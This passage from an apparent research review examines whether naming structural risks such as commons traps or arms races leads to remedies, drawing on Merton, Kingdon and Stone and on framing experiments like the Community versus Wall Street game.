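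Critics who rely on Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy also have to account for the opposite case he describes, the "suicidal prophecy", in which a prediction changes people's behaviour so that it fails to come true. Writers who warn of a danger usually hope for this effect. Which effect a warning has probably depends on how frightened people respond. A depositor who fears for his bank withdraws his money, which makes the danger worse, while a farmer who fears a flood raises his dyke, which reduces it. A warning about overgrazing makes the problem worse when a herder's best response to his neighbours' greed is to graze while there is still grass, but it can help if he has a council to petition.

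Merton also had little faith in information as a cure. He described white trade unionists who kept Black workers out of their unions because they considered them strikebreakers. The exclusion left many of those workers little choice but to take jobs from employers whose staff were on strike. Merton thought an "educational campaign" would not end such prejudice, but Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries where the unions admitted Black workers. He also saw institutional change as the remedy for bank failures. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the years around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average was 28, though some of that fall must be due to the weakest banks having already gone. Merton concluded that people must reject "social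 fatalism" to break such circles.

If telling people the truth is too weak to cure prejudice, the critics need to explain why telling them about a trap would be strong enough to cause despair. They could answer that panic is easier to produce than trust. One depositor can withdraw his savings this afternoon, but it takes a legislature to insure them, and the arithmetic of the ten herders shows how little doubt it takes to undo restraint. That seems a good answer for bank runs. It is much less convincing for dangers that unfold over decades, where no one needs to rush to act before his neighbour.

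### Iron laws and a god

In his lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) described a fatalistic argument, the futility thesis, as one of several that opponents of reform have used since the French Revolution. It holds that any attempt at change only touches the surface, because the "deep" structures of society stay as they were. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, the book that grew out of the lecture, he described it as the claim that reforms will fail to "make a dent", and noted that people who hold it also suspect the motives of those who keep trying.

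Work on structural risk can sound fatalistic because it treats incentives as the deep structure and sermons, pledges and good intentions as the surface. Hirschman's history suggests what such talk might do. From the late nineteenth century, writers in philosophy, psychology and literature scorned the masses and parliaments but proposed few alternative institutions. Hirschman says that, with hindsight, one can easily argue that they shared responsibility for the self-destruction of democracy in Italy and Germany between the wars. To the extent that this is right, he calls it history's most striking self-fulfilling prophecy, produced by the writers least intent on undoing reform. This is about the worst harm that anyone has attributed to description without a remedy. But the argument relies on hindsight, and a lost war and a depression would have strained the German republic even if nobody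 had written against it.

Metaphors may add to the problem. Merton points out that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not influence its orbit, while predicting a bank's collapse can bring it about. Hardin's "remorseless" tragedy and Alexander's god Moloch both describe human arrangements as if, like the comet, they were beyond human influence. Critics argue that this hides the points at which people make choices. In Alexander's own example of corporate subsidies, particular legislators vote for the money in particular sessions, and voters could in principle replace them. Blaming Moloch does not help a voter work out which legislators to write to. A careful reader will understand the god as Alexander meant it, but whether most readers do would need to be tested.

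Still, calling an argument a futility thesis does not refute it. A sympathetic essay in *The New York Review of Books* says Hirschman showed that the standard objections to reform are mechanical and "often wrong", which means they may sometimes be right. A review of his book in the conservative magazine *Chronicles* argues that these theses have some basis in reality. Hirschman himself, writing later in *The American Prospect*, told reformers to take the objections seriously without letting imaginary fears paralyse them. He recalled a memorandum on a plan to deduct child support from absent fathers' wages. It listed many ways the fathers might respond, such as taking undeclared jobs or moving to another state under a new name, but gave little indication of how many would do so. An essay that lists the ways competition could defeat a reform has the same weakness.

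He also warned reformers against the opposite habit of claiming that disaster will follow unless people adopt their plan, which he thought appealed to fear instead of judgment. This warning is awkward for writers on structural risk, because sometimes disaster will follow. If a trap is as bad as described, the risk of discouraging people is a poor reason to keep quiet about it. People who don't know why appeals to conscience fail will keep making them, and repeated failure is discouraging too. Keeping quiet would also require someone to decide who may know the truth. That person would have to keep working despite knowing it, which suggests that others could too.

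However, this defence covers only true descriptions. A writer may have good grounds for saying "the grass will go if nothing changes" but only be guessing that "nothing can change", and can slide from the first claim to the second within a paragraph. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, later accused Hardin of something similar.

An exact description often points to a way out. The numbers that trap the ten herders also show how large a charge would free them. Hardin argued that relying on conscience was futile as part of his case for another remedy, "mutual coercion". His encyclopedia entry for Econlib describes satellite photographs from 1974 that showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in North Africa. The patch was a fenced ranch full of grass, surrounded by ruined land. Its owners had divided it into five parts and grazed one each year,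 so that every part rested for four years. The photographs showed both the trap and one way out of it, though that way was little use to the nomads outside the fence.

### What the complaints predict

Each complaint implies something that a researcher could observe.

| Complaint | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing replaces doing | Readers do less than similar people who read nothing, and feel they have contributed | Readers do as much as others, or more |
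| Describing crowds out solving | As descriptions multiply, work on remedies shrinks or lags behind that in similar fields | Other people take up the description and work out remedies |
| No culprit, no responsibility | Readers blame participants less and want no more rules for them | Blame falls, but support for rules rises |
| Description breeds fatalism | Readers think escape less likely than the facts warrant, and cooperate less or stop backing remedies | Readers grow gloomier but act as before, or do not grow gloomier |

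Readers may do nothing because they are content or because they despair, so researchers need to measure how readers feel as well as what they do. They also need to control who reads what. If gloomy people seek out gloomy essays, researchers who survey Alexander's admirers could mistake the readers' temperament for his influence. They can avoid this by assigning texts at random, and can give one group the plain forecast and another the claim that nothing will help. But most experimenters question people within minutes of reading, and the mood an essay leaves may have lifted, or become a habit, by the time the council meets in spring.

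## The argument that a name works only with a remedy attached

The conditional view holds that naming a danger helps when a remedy comes with the name and does little otherwise. When the council meets in spring, the mood of the schoolteacher's readers may matter less than whether anyone has brought a proposal to vote on. The political scientists John Kingdon and Deborah Stone and the sociologists Robert Benford and David Snow all give reasons for this view, although they were writing about politics in general and differ on what a remedy must include.

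Suppose forty farms pump water from one aquifer, an underground layer of rock that holds water. Each takes 10 units a year, 400 in total, but rain replaces only 300. Neighbours can pump any water a farmer leaves in the ground, so nobody holds back, the water level falls, and everyone has to drill deeper. A retired geologist explains this in the local paper and calls it "the race down". She could end her article there, as much writing on structural risk does, or she could propose that the water board, which already licenses the wells, fit meters, limit each farm to 7.5 units a year and fine any farm that takes more. The farms would then pump 300 units a year, which the rain replaces.

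### A remedy that is ready in time

Kingdon (2013), in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984, describes US federal policymaking as three largely separate streams. In the problem stream, problems compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, ideas for what to do circulate among specialists, staff and lobbyists. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from interest groups and shifts in the public mood. Kingdon rejected the view that policy is made in sequence, with officials noticing a problem, their staff working out the options and someone picking the best one. He argued that a major change becomes possible when someone joins the three streams during a "policy window", which is usually short. The people who do this are policy entrepreneurs, who put time and money into a favourite proposal and wait for a problem they can attach it to.

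Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out the options from scratch, and that most policy windows close unused. A remedy therefore has to exist beforehand, and it takes years to prepare. In Kingdon's account, specialists ask whether it would work, whether it offends their values, what it costs, and whether the public and elected officials would accept it, and they revise it until enough of the answers are good.

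The geologist's proposal would need this kind of work. If an extra unit of water earns a farmer £200, and the board can read a meter on every well, any fine above £200 a unit will deter him. If the board has no meters and its inspector catches only one offender in four, the fine has to exceed £800, and farmers will call that grossly unfair. Someone also has to pay for the meters. If people have already argued about these details for three years when a dry summer comes and the wells fail, the board will have a proposal to vote on. If it first hears of limits that July, it will probably commission a survey, and by the time the survey arrives it will have moved on to other business.

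Kingdon also distinguished a condition from a problem. People put up with many bad conditions, and a condition becomes a problem only when they come to believe that they should do something about it. They may come to believe this because the condition offends their values, because people elsewhere do better, or because someone has put it in a different category. Buses that disabled people cannot board, for example, look like a matter of transport until someone calls them a matter of civil rights. If the farmers had thought of their sinking wells as something to put up with, like the weather, the geologist's name could change their view without a proposed remedy. But Cairney and Zahariadis draw from Kingdon the "partly counter-intuitive" point that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. If so, a missing remedy can break the chain at the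 second link, before the board has discussed the race down.

### What a movement has to supply

When nobody in government is interested in a danger, a movement has to press the case, and it has to persuade people who have never read a policy paper. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, divide this persuasion into three tasks. Diagnosis identifies a problem and says who or what is to blame. Prognosis proposes a solution, or at least a plan of attack. Motivation gives people a reason to join in.

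A purely descriptive paper provides only a diagnosis, and often just half of one, because it leaves out who or what is to blame. The geologist's extra paragraph adds a prognosis, but she still hasn't told anyone when the board meets or why one more farmer in the room would matter. Ciurel (2018) quotes Snow and Benford's earlier work, which says that agreement on causes and solutions "does not automatically produce corrective action". If they are right, a name with a remedy is still not enough to ensure action. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, asks why governments never adopt some of the policies that reach their agendas, which also suggests that having a remedy ready is not enough.

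Benford's research on the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s is the closest thing here to evidence about a structural risk. Activists who stressed how severe and urgent the threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it. They kept going by talking about duty instead, which did not depend on believing they would win. This supports the worry that describing a risk breeds fatalism, though in this case the effect was on the people doing the describing.

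The peace groups also quarrelled bitterly over the main cause of the threat. Some blamed moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry or capitalism, others an outdated geopolitical structure, and others one or both of the superpowers. Benford and Snow say that a diagnosis tends to limit which remedies seem reasonable, though they regard this as a matter for further research. This is plausible because a group that blames arms makers can picket a factory, while a group that blames the structure of world politics has no obvious target for its protest.

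A very broad diagnosis may also be hard to match with a remedy. Gerhards and Rucht, who studied West German protest campaigns, suggested that a frame covering more problems can mobilise more groups, provided people can plausibly connect the problems. Alexander's Moloch covers both arms races and the wages of clothing workers, and this breadth probably helps to explain why so many readers recognise something in it. But a treaty on missiles does nothing for the clothing workers. The breadth that helps a name at the first link may therefore hurt it at the third.

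### Someone in control

Stone (2022) argued in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, first published in 1989, that political fights over a bad condition are largely fights over its cause, because the cause determines who must change or pay. Maricopa Community Colleges' textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* lists her four kinds of causal story. Accidental causes, such as hurricanes, are nobody's fault. Intentional causes involve someone who knowingly did harm, such as a company that chose profit over controlling its pollution. In Stone's scheme, a mechanical cause is a thing or person that carries out somebody else's design, and an inadvertent cause is a deliberate act with unintended harmful effects.

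The response to tobacco has depended heavily on how people describe it. Cairney and Zahariadis note that over five decades people described it as a source of jobs and taxes, as a harmful product that adults are free to use, as a harmful product that the state should regulate, and as part of an epidemic. Describing smoking as a free choice leaves a health ministry little to do beyond informing people, while calling it an epidemic makes it the ministry's responsibility.

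The farmers' race to pump groundwater comes closest to an inadvertent cause, since every farmer pumps on purpose and none of them wants the water table to sink. But the category fits badly, because a careless person can be taught the consequences and the farmers already know them. Stone treated accounts of complex systems separately and thought them of little use in politics. She argued that when harm comes from interactions nobody controls, there is no one to take responsibility and nowhere to apply pressure, so the account works much like a story about fate.

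This is close to a definition of structural risk by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. If Stone is right, the better a writer describes such a risk, the less useful the description is to anyone in politics. Polletta and Chen (2011) add that clear, focused and coherent frames are more likely to win support, and "the biggest farm is stealing our water" is clearer than the accounts of forty farms. The geologist might be tempted to say it, even though closing the biggest farm would leave the other thirty-nine pumping 390 units against the 300 that rain replaces.

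She can do better by pointing to the water board, which is in the same position as the herders' council. Stone herself wrote that a causal story can establish someone as the person who should fix the problem. Someone describing a structural risk can therefore be honest that there is no villain and still address whoever should act. This is harder for some risks. Two rival governments, for example, have no board above them, and each can say that the other should go first.

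Stone bases the claim about complex accounts on argument and examples. The fact that voters punish governments for inflation is a reason not to take the claim too strictly. When experts do not name a responsible party, people evidently choose one themselves, though their choice may be odd. In a survey that Benford and Snow describe, Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government or at politics in general.

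### Names that come first

In its weakest form, the conditional view is true by definition, because officials cannot adopt a remedy that nobody has proposed. The dispute is over who has to supply the remedy, and when. A strict reader might say the author must supply it in the same text, but the theories give little support to that. Kingdon's specialists often devise a policy for a different problem, and members of a movement can divide the three tasks among themselves. The geologist could describe only the sinking water if somebody at the board did the rest.

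The name may even lead to the remedy. Women coined "sexual harassment" before American courts treated it as unlawful discrimination. Kingdon's account also suggests that a name helps most if people know it before a disaster, because he thought a disaster holds officials' attention mainly when it reinforces a concern already at the back of people's minds. Benford and Snow observe that opponents' arguments often force a movement to work out its proposals more fully. Some remedies are also impossible until someone has described the problem, since nobody could have set the limit at 7.5 units before somebody measured the rain.

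A remedy that comes too early can also be wrong. Suppose a quarry has been drawing another 100 uncounted units a year from the aquifer. The limit cuts the farms to 300 units, but the quarry still takes its 100, and the water keeps sinking at half the old speed. The farmers have given up a quarter of their water, and whoever next proposes a limit will be told that the board has already tried one. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs make such mistakes more likely because they arrive with the answer. He built his theory on the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which solutions look for issues "to which they might be an answer". A salesman of water meters, for example, would have welcomed the geologist's article whoever was draining the aquifer. Ostrom made a similar criticism of the remedies Hardin attached to his phrase, because she thought he had overlooked the rules that communities make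 for themselves.

An attached remedy also gives some readers a motive to doubt the problem. A farmer who would have accepted the measurements may dispute them if the remedy threatens his tomato crop.

### How the view could turn out false

Anyone who holds the conditional view can explain almost any failure afterwards. They can say that the danger had no remedy, that the remedy wasn't ready, or that the policy window had closed. Kingdon's vocabulary makes this easy, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that critics have complained for years that researchers apply it loosely. They found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or later chapters on the theory, but only 334 whose abstracts said that they applied, tested or examined it. Researchers have since agreed on shared hypotheses and begun to test them.

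Research on framing has a different weakness. Benford (1997) called for systematic empirical studies more than two decades after the field's founding work, and in 2000 he and Snow singled out an article on feminism in the Czech Republic as one of the few to examine a framing that failed. This matters for the conditional view because researchers who mostly study movements that succeeded will find a diagnosis, a remedy and a call to act in most of them, without knowing how many forgotten movements had all three. They can also mistake the cause of a success. Benford and Snow cite a study by Valocchi which found that the American civil rights movement adopted its language of rights because of who controlled the money, who had access to political elites and whom those elites repressed.

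A fair test would start from a list of dangers as they stood in some past year. Coders who did not know what happened next would judge whether each already had a familiar name, and whether it had a remedy that met Kingdon's criteria and a body able to adopt it. Researchers would then count how many of the dangers governments had acted on twenty years later. With invented figures, the results might look like any of these:

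| State of the danger in the starting year | The name needs a remedy | The remedy does all the work | The name also works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name, no remedy | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Name only | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Remedy only | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Name and remedy | 40% | 40% | 40% |

All three patterns give 40% for dangers with both a name and a remedy, so a researcher who looked only at those dangers could not tell the patterns apart. The conditional view predicts the first pattern, in which a name adds 20 percentage points where a remedy exists and nothing where it doesn't. Either of the other two would refute it, though its supporters might not notice with the second, because dangers with remedies do well in that pattern even though names contribute nothing.

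The coders would have to judge whether a remedy existed as of the starting year. If they judged this at the time of the decision, a case in which the name had led people to develop a remedy would move from the second row to the fourth, and would count as support for the conditional view when it is evidence against it. Even with remedies judged as of the starting year, the same worry could have caused both the name and the decision. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving some people a frightening message with advice on what to do and others the same message without the advice, but these experiments test individuals, and a water board may respond differently.

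## Experiments on whether a label changes behaviour or opinion

Water boards are hard to experiment on, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of a label have mostly used students. To study behaviour, they give every player the same rules and money, change only the name of the game, and count how many players cooperate. To study opinion, they give two groups the same facts in different words and ask what the government should do. In both cases they assign the labels at random, so earlier worry cannot have caused both the label and the response.

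### The same game under two names

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, ran the best-known of these experiments, first with American college students and then with Israeli pilots. Pairs played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, the trap in the second grazing game, where holding back is called "cooperating" and carrying on is called "defecting". The researchers called it the Community Game to half of the players and the Wall Street Game to the other half. Among the students, 67% cooperated in the Community Game and 33% in the Wall Street Game, according to an article in *The Atlantic* quoted in the blog post *메모:// The Name of the Game* (2019). *Paper* (2012), another blogger's summary, gives a first-round gap of 30 to 40 percentage points or more for both students and pilots. Cooperation fell in later rounds under both names, as players responded to defection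 by defecting, but it stayed higher in the Community Game.

People who knew the players did not predict the name's effect. Residential assistants at the students' college and the pilots' instructors guessed who would cooperate, but their guesses did not distinguish cooperators from defectors. Even when the researchers drew attention to the name, these predictors changed their estimates by only 15 to 20 points. Intuition is therefore poor evidence that a label has no effect on behaviour.

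Only 48 students took part in the experiment, however. If they were split evenly between the names and each counts as an independent observation, the margin of error is about 27 points either way, so the true gap could have been anywhere from about 8 to about 60 points. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold and colleagues, 2023) lists the later experiments in which people also played for real money and a community label was compared with a commercial one: Brandts and Schwieren (2009), Ellingsen and colleagues (2012), De Haan and Van Veldhuizen (2015), and Columbus and colleagues (2020).

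| Experiment | Players | Commercial label | Cooperation under "Community" minus cooperation under the commercial label, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and colleagues | 48 | Wall Street | +34.6 |
| Brandts and Schwieren | 93 | Stock Exchange | −0.5 |
| Ellingsen and colleagues | 448 | Stock Market | +18.5 |
| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen | 52 | Banker | −8.9 |
| Columbus and colleagues | 204 | Stock Exchange | +10.7 |

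Brandts and Schwieren used a game for groups of four and measured how much of their money people contributed. The other four experiments used prisoner's dilemmas. Their average gap, weighted by number of players, is about 15.5 points, or about 11 without Ellingsen's large experiment. An average over different labels and designs is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the famous result overstates the effect by a factor of two or three.

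### What a name tells players about each other

A friendly name could make a player want to cooperate, or it could make her expect the other player to cooperate. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, tested these explanations by changing who had a choice. In one version, only one of the two subjects controlled her own action, so she didn't have to guess what the other would choose. If the word "community" made people want to cooperate, it should still have done so here, but the name no longer made a difference. It also made no difference when the players moved in turn, so that the second could see what the first had done. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that labels affect people's beliefs and not their preferences, and that they serve as coordination devices.

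The herder in the second grazing game did better by carrying on, whatever he believed, so beliefs can matter only if many people care about something besides the money. A player who would hate to cheat a cooperator, but would also hate to be the only one cooperating, is in something like the first grazing game, where the outcome depends on trust.

Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2006), in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice*, show how a game's name could change behaviour through guilt. In their public goods experiment, three players each have 20 units of money and choose how much to put into a common pot, which grows by half and is then divided equally. A contributor gets back only 0.5 for each unit he puts in, so a selfish player gives nothing. Now suppose a player feels guilty if he gives less than he thinks the others expect of him, and that avoiding this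 guilt is worth *g* to him for each unit he would fall short. Each additional unit he gives, up to the expected amount, then leaves him better off by *g* − 0.5. If *g* is 0.3, he gives nothing under any name. If *g* is 0.8, he gives exactly what he thinks they expect, so a name that raises that amount from 8 units to 12 raises his contribution equally, even if he doesn't expect the others to give more. In the experiment, wording changed players' contributions, what they expected of others, and what they thought others expected of them.

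Games in which a player doesn't have to guess what the other will do support the same account. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011), in *Do People Care about Social Context?*, used this game to test whether labels still matter when only one subject decides. Bernold and colleagues report that the labels did not matter. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, in *Framing effects in the prisoner’s dilemma but not in the dictator game*, described the choice as either giving to the other player or taking from him. They found that the description influenced behaviour and beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game.

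If labels work by changing what people believe about others, who hears a label matters as much as what it means. In these experiments, every player knows that the researcher announced the same label to everyone, which is nearly the common knowledge that Chwe's argument requires.

Labels can also apply to the moves instead of the whole game. In the 2021 paper *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game*, some players chose between "I cooperate" and "I cheat" and others between neutral letters, and players could pay to punish their partners. The moral words made players more willing to punish defection, and cooperation rose where partners enforced it through punishment. Here the label helped people use a remedy they already had, as the conditional view predicts.

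### Names that do nothing, or the opposite

Bernold and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 188 people in Zurich, to test whether labels act on preferences or beliefs. Each person played a public goods game in a group of four under one of four titles: Community, Wall Street, Environment or just "Game". Each unit a player contributed to the pot returned 0.4 units to that player. When people played once, the title made no significant difference. They gave 56% of their money in the Community version and 57% in the Wall Street version, and their guesses about what others would give were also similar.

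A difference appeared when they played ten rounds, with new partners each time. Average contributions were 56% under Community, 48% under Environment, 42% under the neutral title and 37% under Wall Street. Under Wall Street, contributions fell from 52% to 23% over the ten rounds. The title mainly affected people whose earlier choices showed they cared about others' earnings. Their contributions fell from 76% in the first round to 67% in the last under Community, and from 49% to 29% under Wall Street. More selfish players cut their contributions over time under every title.

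This result deserves some caution because each title had only two sessions of about 24 people, who kept meeting one another as the computer reshuffled the groups. One generous or suspicious session could therefore account for much of the gap, and a significance test that treats the 48 people under each title as independent overstates the evidence. The result also fits Ellingsen's account imperfectly, because the titles did not change what players expected in the first round. Expectations diverged only after people had seen what others did. A title may thus matter less as a forecast of what others will do than as a reason for kind people to persist when others disappoint them.

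Some labels have the reverse of their intended effect. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), a CESifo working paper, reports a repeated game in which some players moved first and others followed. Contributions were significantly higher when the researchers called it the Wall Street game than when they called it the Community game. The difference disappeared once they took account of what players expected of each other and thought others expected of them. So beliefs again seem to carry the effect, but the name pushed them the other way. (Controlling for beliefs cannot settle the matter by itself, since people may adjust what they say about others to justify what they have just done.)

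The same word can also mean different things to different people. Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods*, describe an experiment that Dufwenberg and colleagues ran in both Switzerland and Germany. The word "community" raised contributions among the Swiss and lowered them among the Germans, probably because *Gemeinschaft*, the German for community, has good connotations in Switzerland and bad ones in Germany, for historical reasons. Likewise, Walkowitz and Goerg (2007), in *The Janus Face of Cooperation*, found that Palestinians cooperated substantially more when the researchers presented the choice as a benefit to the other player, while Israelis behaved the same under both presentations. A name for a danger that several countries share therefore needs to work in each of them.

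Researchers also need to compare labels with no label, since the Community label could seem to raise cooperation only because the Wall Street label lowers it. Engel and Rand (2014), in *What does “clean” really mean?*, found that people cooperated as much in a neutrally worded prisoner's dilemma as in one described as a joint effort, and substantially less in one described as a competition. They concluded that people assume a cooperative setting unless told otherwise. Eriksson and Strimling found something similar when they described an unlabelled public goods game to 193 Americans and asked what it reminded them of. The 61% who said teamwork offered to give an average of 56 units out of 100, compared with 45 for the rest.

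If this is right, a competitive label may do more harm in a description of structural risk than a cooperative label does good. "Arms race" is accurate in some cases, but it resembles the wording that reduced cooperation in Engel and Rand's game. Bernold and colleagues, however, found the reverse in their repeated game, where Community did better than the neutral title and Wall Street was not significantly worse. The safer inference is that writers who want to encourage restraint should find out how a competitive name affects their intended readers before using it.

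### Beasts, viruses and the climate

People in opinion experiments are not playing a game, so a label cannot coordinate their choices, but it can still suggest what sort of problem they face and therefore what to do about it. The psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky published the best-known test in 2011. They gave people a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison and asked what the city should do. One version described crime as a beast and the other as a virus. In one of their experiments, 71% of those who read about a beast proposed more enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, against 54% of those who read about a virus. The others preferred social reforms, such as dealing with poverty. When asked what had influenced them, only about 3% of readers mentioned the metaphor, and most pointed to the crime statistics, which were the same in both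 versions. Weiss's theory of unnoticed influence predicts this result.

Gerard Steen and colleagues tried to reproduce this in 2014 with four experiments. They added a version with no metaphor, removed other phrases that might have reinforced the beast or virus metaphor, and in two experiments asked for people's preferences before as well as after reading. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that Americans' opinions about crime had shifted in the meantime, so the list of possible measures no longer divided readers as it had. They reported that the metaphors still influenced people when the materials were updated.

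Both sides could be right. If the metaphor matters only when the list of answers suits it and opinion is in the right state, its effect is real but a writer could not rely on it. The dispute also shows why experiments need a comparison with plain wording. Without Steen's neutral version, a gap of 17 points between beast and virus could mean that the beast metaphor made people harsher, that the virus metaphor made them milder, or both.

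Alexander's Moloch is also a kind of beast, so the original result would suggest that readers might look for an enemy to defeat, though the essay says there isn't one. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving one group the essay's examples with the god and another group the same examples without him, though the experiment would be cheap.

In a survey published in 2011, Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz asked 2,267 Americans whether they thought the climate was changing, using the term "global warming" for some and "climate change" for others. Of those asked about global warming, 68% said it was happening, compared with 74% of those asked about climate change. Among Republicans the figures were 44% and 60%, while among Democrats they were about 87% for both terms. The terms differ slightly in meaning, since a person can doubt that the world is warming and still think the climate is changing.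 But the 16-point gap among Republicans, with none among Democrats, suggests that the words had also become political signals.

Activists and some newspapers later began to prefer the more urgent term "climate crisis". In a study published in 2024, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked more than 5,000 Americans questions about one of several terms. "Climate crisis" and "climate emergency" did not produce more concern, sense of urgency or support for policies than "climate change" and "global warming", which people knew better. This is evidence against the idea that a stronger word will make people care more about a danger they have already heard of. It is weaker evidence about dangers with no familiar name, because the study compared the new terms with ones people had known for decades.

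### One case or the general pattern

Anyone describing a structural risk also has to choose between telling one person's story and describing the pattern that produced it. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar called television news "episodic" when it portrayed single cases, such as one family that had lost its benefits, and "thematic" when it reported general conditions, such as national poverty rates and cuts in spending. In his experiments in the 1980s, people who saw episodic stories about poverty tended to hold the poor responsible, while those who saw thematic stories tended to hold society or the government responsible. The effect did not hold for every issue. Viewers mostly blamed society for unemployment, for example, whichever form they saw.

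Structural accounts are thematic almost by definition. Iyengar's findings on poverty therefore favour them, because readers who hold the government responsible for a trap have somebody to petition. Stone had doubted that complex accounts could give readers anyone to petition. However, a general pattern is hard to picture and may not seem to concern the reader.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a personal story can overcome this problem. Participants answered questions about their lives, and an AI system used the answers to begin a story in which a distant policy danger had reached them. They then continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested phrases. In the first experiment (1,007 participants), some wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second (894 participants),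 the danger was a cyberattack on satellites. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read a ready-made story on the issue, and the other used the same system to write about something unrelated.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.54 means that a randomly chosen person who wrote a personal story would support the policy more than a randomly chosen reader of the ready-made story about 65% of the time. A gap of 0.16 means about 55%, and no gap would mean 50%.

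| Effect of writing a personal story | Against reading a ready-made story | Against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: the danger feels close | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: support for the policy | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellites: the danger feels close | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellites: support for the policy | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The stories made both dangers feel closer by nearly the same amount, but support for policy rose much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had firmer views on science funding, which had received about thirty times as much news coverage in the previous two years. This fits the finding that, among people who knew little about science funding, writing a story raised support by 0.32 compared with reading one, while among the rest it made almost no difference. The researchers did not vary how firm people's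 views were, however, so other differences between the experiments, such as the policy questions, may explain the gap. They asked those questions immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

Some participants also complained of the weakness that Iyengar's distinction would predict. In the first experiment, about 13% of those who gave a substantive criticism said they had thought about their own predicament and lost sight of science funding as a policy. In the second, about 17% said the story described the disruption without explaining how an attack caused it or how policy could prevent it. A writer on structural risk would have to combine the two forms, for example by describing one skipper's empty nets and then explaining how quotas led to them.

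### From students to firms, states and laboratories

These experiments are mainly evidence about individuals with little at stake, and several differences limit how far the results apply to organisations. The most obvious difference is the amount of money involved. The Zurich participants earned about 44 Swiss francs each for two hours, including a fixed payment of 10. When Eriksson and Strimling asked Americans to imagine playing for money, those who heard the name "Teamwork Game" offered 57 units out of 100 and those who heard "Paying Taxes Game" offered 41. When there was a one-in-ten chance of real payment, the gap shrank from 16 units to about 9 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Real money may not have been the only reason, but the smaller gap is consistent with labels having less effect on a firm whose survival is at stake.

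Players in a laboratory also know almost nothing about their situation except the rules and the name, so little else can influence how they see it. Executives at a company know their rivals, investors and costs, and Uber's engineers knew they were in a competition without needing a label. Similarly, in the science funding result, people who already knew the issue hardly changed their opinions. This suggests that names have most influence early, before the people involved have settled on how to understand what they are doing.

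Professional decision-makers may also react differently from students. When elected officials and students played the same kind of cooperation game, the officials were more cooperative on the whole, though some took the maximum amount possible, which no student did. Discussing the game first made students more cooperative but had no significant effect on the officials, so there is little reason to assume that renaming the game would change how officials play. No experiment in this group tested a cabinet or a board of directors, where several people have to agree and each answers to somebody else.

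Laboratory results could also understate the effect of a name. Participants hear a label once, while an official may hear a phrase in public use hundreds of times over ten years, from people whose respect she wants. The Zurich experiment found an effect only when people played repeatedly, so a single round may be too short to show one.

Suppose nevertheless that a good name worked as well on AI companies as "Community" did on Ellingsen's students, and raised each company's chance of holding back from a dangerous step from 50% to 68.5%. With two companies that decide independently, the chance that both hold back would rise from 25% to 47%, which would be very valuable. With five companies, the chance that all hold back would rise only from 3% to 15%. If one company taking the step is enough to cause an accident, the chance of an accident would still be about 85%. The name would do far more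 good where the danger grows with the number of companies that take the step, because each company that holds back would then reduce the danger.

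## How named problems have and have not entered policy

Researchers cannot introduce a new term to half the world's governments, withhold it from the rest and compare their laws. The nearest thing to such an experiment on a national scale involved news articles. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, worked with 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of them in the main experiments. For each experiment, they chose one of eleven policy areas, such as immigration or climate, and had two to five outlets prepare articles on a single subject within it. They then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose which week the articles would run. They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016, comparing how much Americans wrote about the policy area on Twitter in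 the two weeks.

Articles on one subject by about three small outlets raised the number of posts about the whole policy area by 19.4% on the first day. The effect then shrank and was gone by the sixth day. Over the week the articles produced 13,166 additional posts, equal to 62.7% of an ordinary day's posts or about 10% of the week's. More people also posted, so the increase did not come only from the same enthusiasts posting more. The balance of opinion moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view the articles took, though King and colleagues point out that people may have spoken up without changing their minds.

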